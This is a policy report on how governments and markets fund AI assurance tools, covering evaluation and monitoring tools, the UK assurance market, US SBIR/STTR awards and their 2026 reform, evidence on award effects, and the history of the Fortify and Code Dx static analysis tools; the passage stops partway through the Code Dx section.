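# Small business research grants, prizes and procurement as ways to develop AI assurance tools

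## What are AI assurance tools, and who pays for them now?

AI assurance means measuring and checking whether an AI system behaves as required, and giving other people good reason to rely on the result. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines it in much the same way. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, for example, usually cannot see how the system reaches its answers, so its staff have to trust somebody's account of how often it goes wrong, and assurance is meant to give them good reason to do so.

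Checking AI requires tools, mostly software, that someone has to pay for. Governments have faced the same problem with tools for checking ordinary software for decades, and have responded with research awards to small companies, defence research programmes, prizes and purchasing rules.

### Kinds of tool

An evaluation tool measures a system's abilities, reliability or safety, usually before anyone uses the system. The most familiar kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Running a benchmark requires a test harness, which is software that sends each question to the model, collects and scores the replies, and keeps a log. The UK's AI Security Institute built a harness called Inspect and gives it away. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checking of AI, calls Inspect and Stanford University's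 HELM "a real start" on shared tools. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that a benchmark is only a test. Somebody still has to decide what a good result would be, choose the methods and interpret the numbers.

Benchmarks include only the questions their makers thought of. Other tools search for failures nobody has listed, typically by attacking the system, which the field calls red-teaming. Two specialist organisations, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, test whether a model's safeguards withstand "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Red-teaming can find failures but can't show that none remain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst failure testers find as a lower bound, meaning that the worst case is at least that bad.

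Tests before release also miss whatever changes afterwards. Monitoring tools track a system in use and flag or record failures. A simple example is stampr-AI, which checks for changes in the "fingerprint" of AI models that outside software reaches through an interface. This gives outsiders a chance to notice when a developer alters a model without announcing it, and to realise that earlier test results may no longer apply. A company that runs an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, needs much more extensive monitoring. An agent that processes insurance claims, for example, can go wrong partway through a long chain of steps even if the underlying model has not changed.

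Record-keeping tools help auditors check what a developer tested, when, and whether the system on sale is the one in the test report. Brundage and colleagues describe a cryptographic commitment, which works roughly like a tamper-evident seal. The developer computes a short code from the system and gives it to the auditor, and if the system later changes, its code no longer matches. Researchers want to combine these commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, so that a developer could prove some property of a model while keeping the model secret. This still takes too much computation for practical use at scale.

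### Who builds them and who pays

AI developers do much of the testing of their systems in-house. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessors have a fraction of the developers' computing budget, staff and specialised tools. Developers also bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of the company's methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks.

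Many of the best-known outside evaluators are non-profits. METR, which assesses the most capable ("frontier") models, is funded by donations, and AI companies give it model access and free usage. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and that the non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators. Funding across the field is a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is unpredictable and too small for the job, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund.

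Start-ups and consultancies, such as Humane Intelligence and the assurance firm BABL AI, mostly sell to companies that deploy AI. The defence contractor Booz Allen also evaluates systems for its clients. Among government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a substantially smaller budget. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the start of 2026 that the non-profits and public institutes together employed only a few hundred people full time on the safety of frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, at 15 to 20.

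The whole assurance market is much larger, and the fullest official figures for it are British. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK. They employed about 12,600 people and produced £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of a firm's output minus what it buys in. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance, and they produced £0.36 billion of the gross value added, a bit over a third. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that use AI and do assurance in-house.

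These numbers cover consulting, advice and training as well as technical tools, so the market for tools alone must be smaller. They are also two years old, and the field changes quickly. The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* has newer counts for AI security alone, with 66 providers in a 2025 study and 111 in a 2026 one, though some of that rise may come from a change of method. Forecasts are less reliable still. DSIT's 2024 projection for 2035 was £6.53 billion if recent growth continued, while the 2025 roadmap's was £18.8 billion if barriers to adopting AI come down.

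### Why a market might supply too few

DSIT commissioned its economic analysis from the consultancy Frontier Economics, which concluded that both supply and demand were below their potential. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* attributes this to unequal information between buyers and sellers, benefits that spill over to people who do not pay, uncertainty about how AI will develop, and coordination failures. Together with developers' control over access to their models, these problems make a fairly strong case that the market alone will supply too few assurance tools.

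If a small firm builds a test that reveals a dangerous flaw in a popular model, the benefits spill over to the model's users, to rival developers who check for the same flaw, and to people who would have been harmed without using the product. The firm can't charge most of them. Developers face a version of this problem too, because a careful company pays for thorough testing while a careless one can make similar safety claims for less.

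Buyers also struggle to tell a good test from a bad one. Shea Brown, who runs BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work." The UK roadmap cites an estimate by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Customers who can't judge quality won't pay extra for it, so firms that spend money on quality lose out to firms that don't. The AI Security Institute has judged the science too immature for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

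The problem is worse when the customer is the company being tested, because it may prefer a lenient test. Financial auditing is the standard example. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and the auditor missed a major fraud. To prevent this, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), written by a group of evaluation organisations, would bar any payment that depends on what the evaluator finds. Critics doubt that this is enough. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the forum's members share staff and funders with the AI industry and with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risk from AI. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives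 also consider existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers, but free model access is also valuable, and a developer can withdraw it.

Developers' control over access is the part of the argument most specific to AI. A toy-safety laboratory can buy the toy it tests, but testing a frontier model in depth requires the developer's permission, and the developer decides how much to show. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' own association, describes its members as engaging assessors at the times and depths the members judge most useful. Most evaluators can only send the model questions and read the answers. Brundage and colleagues note that even then, evaluators can face tight query limits, model updates in the middle of a test, and providers that substitute a weaker version without saying so when their servers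 are busy. Evaluators who hope to test a developer's next model also have a reason to be lenient about the current one. Anthropic's arrangement with METR improves on this, but Anthropic chose the evaluator and set the terms.

AI tests also go out of date quickly. The maker of a benchmark may have only months to earn back its cost, while a firm that makes crash-test dummies can sell the same design for years. A high score means little once the questions leak into a model's training data, and developers often decline to promise that they won't train on evaluation data. Stronger models also need harder tests, which can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one tester said that to check responsibly whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy details of such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the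 governments of Russia and North Korea.

However, developers and insurers already have good reasons to pay. A developer who finds a fault before release avoids an expensive incident, gains an advantage with cautious customers such as banks and government departments, and has evidence to show a court if something later goes wrong. Insurers need data on how often AI fails before they can price a policy. Some have started to exclude AI harms from their cover, so businesses are looking for ways to regain it. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard that would let insurers offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Manufacturers have long paid Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, to certify their goods, because shoppers avoid products without a trusted mark. British figures also suggest that there is a market for assurance. DSIT counted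 84 specialist assurance firms, compared with 17 in the government's 2023 study of the AI sector, and attributes the rise to two years of growth.

Brundage and colleagues set out most of this reply, and several of them work for organisations that would gain from more auditing. Even so, they do not think the market will do the job alone, because some frontier developers barely sell to businesses and some may see a short-term gain in cutting corners. They expect insurance to help most with everyday operating risks and much less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Buyers also seem lukewarm. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which built and tested an assurance framework, concluded that there is currently no incentive to go through such a process. DSIT found that most customers wanted assurance mainly to protect their reputations, and that only 35%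 of the business leaders it surveyed were familiar with red-teaming.

Companies seem willing to pay for assurance tools when they keep the benefit. A bank will buy a test of its own chatbot, but it has much less reason to fund a benchmark that every bank can use for free, or a monitor that alerts the public when another company's model has changed. So the case for public money is strongest for shared and independent tools, and weak for a company's testing of its own product.

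### Push funding, pull funding and the valley of death

Funders who want more of these tools can use push or pull funding. Push funding pays for development whether or not it succeeds, so the funder has to pick a promising team in advance and loses its money if the project fails. Pull funding promises money for a result, through a prize or a purchase, for example. Developers risk their own money, and the funder has to describe the result well enough to recognise it. Describing the result is difficult for AI assurance tools because, by Brown's account, there are no hard standards for what counts as sufficient testing of an AI system.

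Push funding, such as research grants, often runs out in the "valley of death", the gap between a research prototype and a product that customers or investors will pay for. A grant can take a team as far as working code and a published paper, but research funders rarely cover the support staff, security reviews and salespeople needed to turn the code into something a hospital can install. AI assurance looks prone to this problem. Panellists quoted in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* thought that the technical tools were advancing rapidly, but that demand for independent assurance remained too weak and venture capitalists were hesitant. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that obstacles in that sector include a lack of long-term funding and slow government purchasing,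 according to techUK's summary of the same title.

Governments have four main instruments for pushing and pulling.

In the United States, small business research awards come from the SBIR and STTR programmes, which reserve part of federal agencies' research budgets for small companies. The awards are push funding that pays for a feasibility study and then a prototype. The final stage, commercial or government use, must be funded from other sources.

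The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, sets a hard technical goal and pays several teams at once to pursue it over a few years. This is also push funding, but on a larger scale, and large companies and universities can win it too.

In a challenge prize, a funder publishes a task and pays whoever performs best on it or completes it first. Entrants usually pay for their own attempts, so a prize is a form of pull funding.

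A procurement requirement is a condition that a product or its seller must meet before a government will buy, such as proof that an outside party has tested the system. It leads sellers to spend money on testing at little direct cost to the government, but it gives no incentive to developers who don't want government customers.

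## How do SBIR and STTR awards work, and what do they change for the winner?

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) in 1982 and the Small Business Technology Transfer programme (STTR) in 1992. A federal agency that spends more than $100 million a year on research outside its own laboratories must set aside 3.2% of that money for SBIR awards to small companies. Agencies that spend more than $1 billion must set aside another 0.45% for STTR, in which the company works with a university or other research institution. Eleven agencies run SBIR programmes, and six of them also run STTR. The Small Business Administration (SBA) writes the common rules, and each agency chooses its own topics and winners.

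The latest detailed totals are for fiscal year 2023, when agencies made 6,307 awards worth $4.48 billion, according to *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Department of Defense made about half of the awards, worth $2.32 billion. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), came next with $1.35 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) gives a higher total for fiscal year 2022, with $4.4 billion for SBIR and $662 million for STTR. That total probably includes money that agencies added to older awards, whereas GAO's covers new ones.

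### From a topic to a contract

Suppose a twelve-person company makes software that looks for failures in image-recognition systems. A few carmakers use it, and the founders want to sell it to the Air Force.

The founders start with a solicitation, a published call that lists topics. A conventional topic specifies what the agency wants, often very narrowly. One Air Force topic was "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials." If no topic mentions tests for image recognition, the founders can wait or try an open topic, in which firms propose any technology that the Air Force might need. The Air Force introduced open topics in 2018, and since 2022 Congress has required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR programme to run at least one a year. Open topics accounted for about half of all award money in 2023. The National Science Foundation (NSF)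 used only open topics, while NASA used none. However, GAO found that more than a third of the calls that three agencies labelled conventional were as broad as other agencies' open ones.

The company must be a for-profit business with no more than 500 employees, and US citizens or permanent residents must generally own at least half of it. The ownership rule matters to AI start-ups because they often sell large stakes to investors early. Venture funds can hold minority stakes without affecting eligibility. If several funds together own a majority, the company can apply only to agencies that have chosen to admit such firms, and Congress has capped the share of SBIR money that those agencies may spend on them. A company is generally ineligible if a single fund owns a majority. The company can subcontract at most a third of a first-phase SBIR project and half of a second-phase one. STTR is a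 better fit for founders who rely on a university laboratory for more than that.

At the Air Force, several government experts score each proposal separately for its technology, its team and its chances of commercial use. The Air Force adds up the scores and funds the highest-scoring proposals first until the money runs out. Price doesn't affect the ranking as long as it is under the maximum. According to the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026), the department funds about a fifth of first-phase applications. The Army's rate in 2022 was only 9%.

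A successful proposal wins a Phase I award, which pays for a feasibility study. Defence agencies pay about $150,000 on average for up to a year's work, and SBA lets agencies award up to about $314,000 without special permission. Air Force open topics pay less. They originally paid $50,000 for up to three months' work, and now pay up to $75,000. The company's main job under these awards is to find an Air Force office that might buy the product, and to report on how that office would use it.

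Phase II pays for a prototype. The typical defence award is $1 million over two years, and the ceiling without a waiver is about $2.1 million. The National Academies matched Phase I projects to later Phase II awards and found that ordinary firms converted almost half of their projects until 2018, but fewer than 30% of those that began in 2020. Some of the drop may be because firms had less time to convert the later projects. Some agencies let a company skip Phase I if it has already built a working prototype with other money.

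The SBIR and STTR process is slow for AI. SBA expects most agencies to make an award within 180 days of a call's closing date. Counting that wait, a firm that goes through both phases at the usual pace needs three and a half years or more. Benchmarks go out of date too quickly for this timetable, which better suits a test harness or monitoring product that the firm can keep updating.

Phase III has no SBIR money. An agency, a defence contractor or a private customer pays for further development or buys the product. The earlier phases give the company a legal advantage, because an agency can buy technology developed under an SBIR award directly from the firm, without holding a competition. The National Academies estimate that this saves several months of proposal writing and selection. No agency has to buy this way, so our company still needs an official with a budget who wants to test image-recognition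 systems.

The company also keeps the rights to the data and software it produces. Under SBA's rules, the government can use the data and software for its own purposes, but for at least 20 years it generally can't disclose them outside government. Without this protection, an agency could give the company's code to a larger rival and ask for a cheaper version. The protection also limits what the public gets from an award, because the winner doesn't have to share its tools.

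Firms sometimes go quickly from a small award to a large contract. Ascendant Engineering Solutions won a $149,000 Phase I award in September 2016 for work on gimbals, the pivoting mounts that hold cameras steady, and received a $7.5 million Air Force contract for tactical gimbals in February 2018. The weapons company Anduril got its first US government contract through an Air Force open topic in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had at least $756 million in military contracts. Such successes are unusual, and Phase III is hard to measure more generally because government databases miss much of the money from subcontracts and private investment. The Navy does track it, and *DON FY 23 SBIR Year in Review* records more than $1 billion in Phase III commitments for the second year running. The Navy spent about $255 million on SBIR and STTR awards that year, but those commitments grew out of many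 earlier years of awards, so the two figures don't give a rate of return.

### The lapse

Congress has to renew both programmes every few years. Their authority expired on 30 September 2025, and agencies could not issue new awards until President Trump signed the Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act, now Public Law 119-83, on 13 April 2026. The lapse was the programmes' first shutdown, according to Representative Beth Van Duyne, who managed the bill in the House. The House had passed a simple one-year extension before the deadline, but the Senate didn't agree to it while members argued over reforms.

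Representative Nydia Velázquez said in debate that the lapse had frozen nearly $6 billion (Congressional Record, 2026). That is more than agencies award in a normal year, so it probably describes a full year's money, most of which firms can still win. The Act lets agencies carry unspent 2026 funds into 2027, but firms still lost time. A company that finished Phase I in autumn 2025 had to pay its engineers from other sources for half a year or let them go. Representative Zoe Lofgren said the halt had affected clinical trials as well as companies and their staff.

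Agencies also needed time to restart. NIH (2026) announced new calls and a webinar for applicants in June, two months after the signing. The authority now runs to 30 September 2031, which gives firms more than five years in which to plan.

### What Public Law 119-83 changed

The Act requires every agency to limit how many proposals one company may submit, starting in fiscal year 2027. An agency can set the limit per year, per solicitation or per topic, and can waive it for urgent topics, up to 5% of its topics in a year. HHS adopted a strict limit early, with a maximum of nine applications per company per year across the whole department, according to NIH's *Notice of Information* (2026). The Defense Department, according to the trade site Autonomy Global's *Show Me The Quan!*, allows one proposal per topic. That is much looser for a firm that applies to dozens of conventional topics, but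 it could be tighter for a start-up with three good ideas for the same open topic.

Security screening also became broader. A 2022 law already required agencies to check applicants for foreign ties, but they did so unevenly. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2026) found that by August 2025 only three of SBA's twelve recommended practices were in use at all eleven agencies, and that two agencies did not assess every applicant's cybersecurity. Agencies must now also look at investors, technology licences, joint ventures and other business ties involving countries of concern. They must reject a firm with a risky connection to an organisation on any of several federal lists, such as the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and they can reject one for any other security risk they consider serious enough.

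A rejected firm can apply again later. The Act also directs agencies to explain why they rejected a firm, though they can decide how much to reveal. HHS has said that it will name the category of risk. Young AI companies often have foreign investors and researchers, so they may find it hard to know in advance whether they will pass.

Several smaller changes address the gap between research funding and sales, known as the "valley of death". Winners can spend up to $50,000 per Phase II project on business help, and can now use that money to hire or train their own staff as well as to pay consultants. SBA must train government buyers to use Phase III contracts and the data rights that go with them. Agencies must label Phase III purchases in the federal contract database, which should eventually show how many awards lead to a sale. The Energy Department and NASA can now also let firms skip Phase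 I.

#### Breakthrough awards

The Act's largest change is a new Phase II award called the strategic breakthrough award, which can be worth up to $30 million, about fourteen times the ordinary ceiling. To qualify, a company must already have won at least one Phase II award, match the money in full with new private capital or with government funds from outside the first two SBIR and STTR phases, and use market research to show that its technology works as a solution. The agency can pay in stages over at most four years as the company reaches milestones.

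The Defense Department sets extra conditions. At least a fifth of the matching money must come from new defence funding outside SBIR, so a $30 million award requires $6 million from a military buyer. A senior acquisition official must also commit to including the product in the department's multi-year spending plan, so in effect the firm needs a customer before it gets the award. An AI monitoring company that sold to a military office could qualify, but a team that publishes free benchmarks would find the matching rule almost impossible to meet. One selection factor might help makers of assurance tools, since an agency may consider whether private investors have put too little money into a field.

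The statute lets an agency spend up to 0.5% of its whole outside research budget on breakthrough awards, taking the money from its SBIR set-aside. Since the set-aside is 3.2% of the same budget, almost a sixth of an agency's SBIR money could go to these awards. The Congressional Research Service's summary gives a much lower limit of 0.5% of SBIR funds, which would allow the Defense Department about $10 million a year, a third of one full award.

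Only agencies that must spend more than $100 million a year on SBIR can use the new power, and five agencies passed that mark in 2023. The table below estimates each one's outside research budget by dividing its SBIR and STTR awards by 3.65%, the combined set-aside for the two programs.

| Agency | Awards in 2023 | Estimated outside research budget | 0.5% of that budget | Full $30 million awards a year |
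|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | $2,323 million | $63.6 billion | $318 million | 10 |
| Health and Human Services | $1,350 million | $37.0 billion | $185 million | 6 |
| Energy | $306 million | $8.4 billion | $42 million | 1 |
| National Science Foundation | $214 million | $5.9 billion | $29 million | 0 |
| NASA | $183 million | $5.0 billion | $25 million | 0 |

That comes to about 17 full awards a year. The estimate is rough, because agencies don't award exactly the required percentage each year, and NSF is so close to $30 million that a slightly larger budget would give it one full award. Agencies could make more awards by making them smaller. They could also make none, since the Act sets only a maximum.

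The Defense Department's $318 million could instead pay for about 150 ordinary Phase II awards at the full $2.1 million each.

### Does winning make a difference?

Companies that win SBIR awards often do well afterwards, but this is weak evidence that the awards helped. Reviewers try to pick good companies, and good companies would have found customers and investors anyway. A fair test would compare winners with rejected applicants that were equally promising.

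*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) uses Air Force scoring records to compare winners with losers that scored almost as well. Within each topic, the Air Force ranks proposals by score and funds them until the budget runs out. The lowest-scoring winner and the highest-scoring loser may differ by a point or so, and the size of the budget, which is unrelated to either company's quality, determines which one gets the award. Economists call a comparison around such a cutoff a regression discontinuity design. If winners just above the line later do much better than losers just below it, the award is the likely cause.

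The main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019, when the Air Force ran open and conventional topics side by side, and that had never won an SBIR award before. Howell and colleagues followed them to January 2023. For each outcome, such as whether a firm later won an ordinary defence contract, they estimated an equation of roughly this form:

outcome = β₁ × (won an award) + β₂ × (won an award in an open topic) + adjustments for rank, score and topic

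Winning an award in a conventional topic changed a firm's chance of a later defence contract outside SBIR by −8.6 percentage points, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect of winning in an open topic was 20.0 points higher, so an open award raised that chance by 11.4 points, about 69% of the average rate in the sample.

Open awards also raised the chance of later venture capital investment by 12 percentage points, the chance of a patent by 8.9 points, and the chance of a patent that drew on an unusually wide range of earlier technology by 7 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. They seemed to make firms more likely to win further SBIR awards, but this result was only weakly significant. Conventional awards made between 2003 and 2016 showed no benefit either, so the lack of benefit was not a temporary result of competition from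 open topics.

The comparison would fail if reviewers could push favoured firms over the cutoff, but Howell and colleagues found no sign of this. Firms did not bunch just above the cutoff, and winners and losers near it looked alike on every earlier characteristic the economists checked. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and none could easily control the total. The results also hardly changed when the economists looked only at the two ranks on each side of the cutoff.

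Companies that apply to open topics are more often based in technology centres such as Silicon Valley, and more likely to have venture funding already, than those that apply to conventional topics. Howell and colleagues tested in three ways whether this explains the results. They controlled for firms' age, size and type of technology. They compared narrow conventional topics with broader ones, and found that winning led to more and better patents in the broader ones. They also studied 507 firms that had applied to conventional topics before trying an open one, and found that an open award raised these firms' chance of a later defence contract by 15.1 percentage points. The venture capital effect in this group was no longer statistically significant once they added controls, so part of that result may depend on which firms apply.

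The evidence for open topics is therefore good, but the size of their effects is uncertain. The confidence interval around the 11.4-point estimate is wide. In the economists' most pessimistic calculation, hidden differences between firms could account for about half of the gap between open and conventional awards in contracts and venture funding. The contract data also track companies, so a firm that won an award for one product and later sold the military a different one still counts as a success. Two of the four co-authors had ties to the programme's parent organisation, since Jason Rathje works for the Air Force and Sabrina Howell was an unpaid government employee for the project.

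Howell and colleagues think a $50,000 award can have such effects mostly because it gives a firm access to a potential military customer. A start-up with an interested Air Force office can show venture investors that it may gain a very large customer, and investors also know that Phase II could follow. Open topics work best when firms know of useful technology that the military hasn't thought to ask for. AI testing may be such a case, since an Air Force office may not know what tests exist. The effect on contracts was also larger among firms outside the aerospace and defence industry. However, the study counted contracts, investment and patents, which don't show whether a product works well. That is a serious gap for testing tools, because buyers often can't judge their quality.

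#### Earlier studies

*The Government as Venture Capitalist* (Lerner, 1999) compared SBIR winners with similar companies over a decade. The winners grew faster, but only in areas that already had a lot of venture capital activity, and extra awards did not bring extra growth. The study matched companies on visible features, so it can't rule out that reviewers spotted other strengths in the winners that could explain their growth.

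Scott Wallsten was more pessimistic in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (2000). He found that larger and more research-intensive firms won more awards, that the awards did not increase employment, and that firms cut their own research spending by about a dollar for each dollar they received. If the last finding were generally true, SBIR would pay for work that companies were going to do anyway.

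In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell applied the cutoff method to Energy Department awards. An early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later venture investment and increased its patents and revenue. The gains went mostly to new entrants and firms short of money. This is the strongest evidence against Wallsten's result, at least for young companies, because a firm that has no money for research cannot cut its research spending.

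Two differences may explain why specific awards worked at the Energy Department and not at the Air Force. Howell and colleagues point out that Energy topics are much broader, covering for example all solar hardware and software, and so resemble open topics. The Energy Department also gives a larger share of its awards to newcomers. In 2019 about half of its winners had not won in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Defense Department.

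The evidence for larger, later awards is much weaker. Howell and colleagues found no effect from winning a Phase II award at the Air Force, though the prospect of one may encourage Phase I winners and their investors. This is a reason to doubt that $30 million breakthrough awards will achieve a lot. However, the finding may not apply to them, because they come with matching money and, at the Defense Department, a commitment to buy, which ordinary Phase II awards lack.

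### Firms that live on repeated awards

Critics have complained since at least the early 1990s that some companies treat SBIR as their business, writing excellent proposals and winning dozens of awards but selling little. People in the field call them "SBIR mills". GAO reported in 1992 that frequent winners commercialised their products at a significantly lower rate than other firms.

A few firms win many awards and take a noticeable share of the money. Between 2012 and 2023, 5,542 companies won Phase I awards from the Defense Department. Of these, 55% won exactly one, and 17 won more than a hundred. The National Academies looked at firms that had won more than 50 Phase I awards in a recent five-year period. Between 8 and 19 firms met that threshold in any given year, and they received 13% of the department's Phase I awards over the period and 14% of the money.

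The National Academies defend these firms. Until 2018 the firms turned about 60% of their Phase I projects into Phase II awards, compared with 45% to 50% for other firms. They were also more likely than a comparison group to obtain patents, private investment and later defence contracts. They employed an average of 44 lead researchers each, some of whom might never have applied alone. Many of the firms serve military needs that no private customer shares, so low commercial sales may be a poor measure of their usefulness.

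One weakness of this defence is that a company that wins 50 competitions is probably better than average at research or at writing proposals, and either would raise its conversion rate even if the fiftieth award did no good. Howell and colleagues' cutoff method handles this problem better, and they found that conventional awards mainly lead to more awards. But their main sample left out previous winners, so it is better evidence of how firms become dependent on SBIR than of what repeat winners contribute.

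Congress and SBA have tried several rules for firms that win many awards. Since 2023, a firm with more than 50 Phase I awards in five years has had to turn half of them into Phase II awards. A firm with more than 50 Phase II awards in ten years has had to show an average of $250,000 in private sales or investment per award, or $450,000 if it has more than 100 awards. Firms that fall short face a limit on new awards for a year. The National Academies object that these rules ignore sales to the government, which is the main customer for many defence products.

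SBA's newest proposal, *Updated Minimum Performance Standards for Commercialization for Firms that Receive Funding* (2026), avoids that problem. It would apply to any company with more than 25 Phase II awards in five years. In the 2027 assessment, at least a third of the company's revenue would have to come from outside the first two SBIR and STTR phases, rising to half from 2028. Revenue from government contracts would count toward that share. A company that fell short could not apply for a new Phase I award, or skip straight to Phase II, for a year. SBA planned to put the rule into effect on 15 November 2026, after a public comment period.

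Jerry Coughter of SSTI, a non-profit that follows technology policy, found only 27 firms above the 25-award threshold between 2021 and 2025. A start-up that makes AI testing tools is in no danger of crossing that threshold. It has more to gain from the rule than to lose, because it competes with those 27 firms for the same conventional topics.

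## How did research grants become commercial software testing tools?

The cutoff studies measure how often awards lead to contracts, patents and investment, but they can't show how a particular testing tool got from a laboratory to its customers. Static analysis tools, which check a program's source code for flaws without running it, are a good example of that path because government research money supported several of them and some are decades old. *Evaluating Bug Finders*, a paper by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares these tools to compilers because both take a program as input. The tools output a list of suspected bugs.

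Suppose a program sets aside space for 20 characters of a customer's name, then copies in whatever the customer types. A customer who types 500 characters will overwrite the neighbouring memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this flaw, called a buffer overflow, to take control of the computer. Ordinary testing misses the flaw unless somebody tries a very long name. A simple static analysis tool looks for copying commands known to be risky. A better one works out where the text came from and whether the program checked its length before copying it. Both kinds miss some flaws and produce false positives, which are warnings about code that is fine.

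### Fortify

Fortify, one of the first successful products of this kind, began at Reliable Software Technologies, a Virginia company renamed Cigital in 2000. The company started in 1992 as a research laboratory funded entirely by federal grants. McGraw (2011), in *Technology Transfer*, counts more than $15 million in government awards for all its research, from DARPA, the National Security Agency (NSA), NASA and others. McGraw was Cigital's chief technology officer, so this is an insider's account, though he is fairly frank about the product's faults.

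DARPA paid for some of the early work on scanning code. More money came from NIST's Advanced Technology Program (ATP), which shared the cost of risky research with companies. American Banker's *Tech Bytes* reported that the firm had received $2.4 million from ATP to find ways of certifying the security of software components for online commerce. The government probably paid less than that, because *Benefits and Costs of ATP Investments in Component-Based Software* (White and Gallaher 2002) lists $2.358 million as the project's whole budget, and ATP paid just under $2 million towards most projects of this type.

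The researchers planned to put each component through a series of security tests and digitally sign the ones that passed. The signature would have served as a certificate for buyers, but the product that eventually sold was a scanner for programmers.

The first public result was a free scanner called ITS4, which Viega (2000) announced on a security mailing list in February 2000, in *ITS4 software security scanner*. ITS4 had a database of dangerous commands in the C and C++ programming languages and flagged each one it found. McGraw calls it a "glorified grep", after a standard program for searching text, and considered it much too simple for industrial use.

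Cigital meanwhile used the ATP money to build a better prototype, Mjolner, and the research also produced two patents. Mjolner converted source code into a structured form, as a compiler does, which let it search for more complicated patterns than a list of commands could describe. But only scientists could really use it.

Between 2000 and 2002 Cigital renamed the prototype SourceScope and tried to sell it directly to users, but every attempt failed. SourceScope needed several other free tools to work, and users had to know how to navigate a program's code while reviewing it. Cigital's own consultants used it on paid code reviews, so the company kept a team of engineers working on it. McGraw calls such a product "consultingware", meaning software that works well enough for an expert who is willing to forgive its faults.

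In 2003 Ted Schlein, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, contacted McGraw about starting a software security company. Cigital licensed SourceScope and its rules for recognising flaws to the start-up that became Fortify, which then had four employees, all founders. Fortify's engineers took the prototype apart and rebuilt it, worked closely with early customers and hired usability consultants. McGraw describes the cost only as "huge amounts of time and money", but he thinks the technology took seven years at Fortify to be fully ready.

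Fortify also had to cover sales costs. Securosis, a security research firm, described Fortify's customers as mostly very large companies, which take a long time to decide and often need professional help to install the product. The government became a customer too. In December 2007, Cigital announced that the Air Force had hired a team including Cigital and Fortify to run a software assurance centre. The contract was worth at least $10.2 million and up to $75 million over two years, shared among at least five companies.

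HP (2010) completed its purchase of Fortify on 22 September 2010 without disclosing the price. Daly (2010), in *Arms race M&A in application security*, estimated the price at about $275 million, including payments that depended on later results, and Fortify's annual sales at about $60 million. Securosis heard rumours of a price between $200 million and $270 million and of lower sales than Daly estimated. It expected HP's sales force to be better than Fortify's at winning large customers. Fortify has changed hands twice since then and has belonged to OpenText since 2023.

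McGraw credits ATP with helping the scanner through the valley of death between research and commercial product, although he says it was still only "almost-usable" afterwards. The grants paid for the scanning method, the patents and a working prototype, but not for the rebuilding, the usability work or the sales force. Without Cigital's consulting business, the prototype might not have lasted until a venture capitalist took an interest.

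It is harder to say whether buyers would have had good static analysis tools without the grants. IBM bought Ounce Labs, a rival of Fortify, in 2009 for about $25 million by Daly's estimate, and Securosis names four other companies that were competing with Fortify. Some of these companies may also have drawn on public research, but the competition makes it unlikely that this one set of grants created the market.

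### Code Dx

The second tool exists because different static analysis tools find different flaws. When the NSA tested five of them, 84% of the flaws were each found by only one tool. A careful buyer therefore needs several tools, and each produces a long list of warnings in its own format. Secure Decisions, a division of the New York software company Applied Visions, proposed a program that would merge the lists, remove duplicates and help programmers decide what to fix first.

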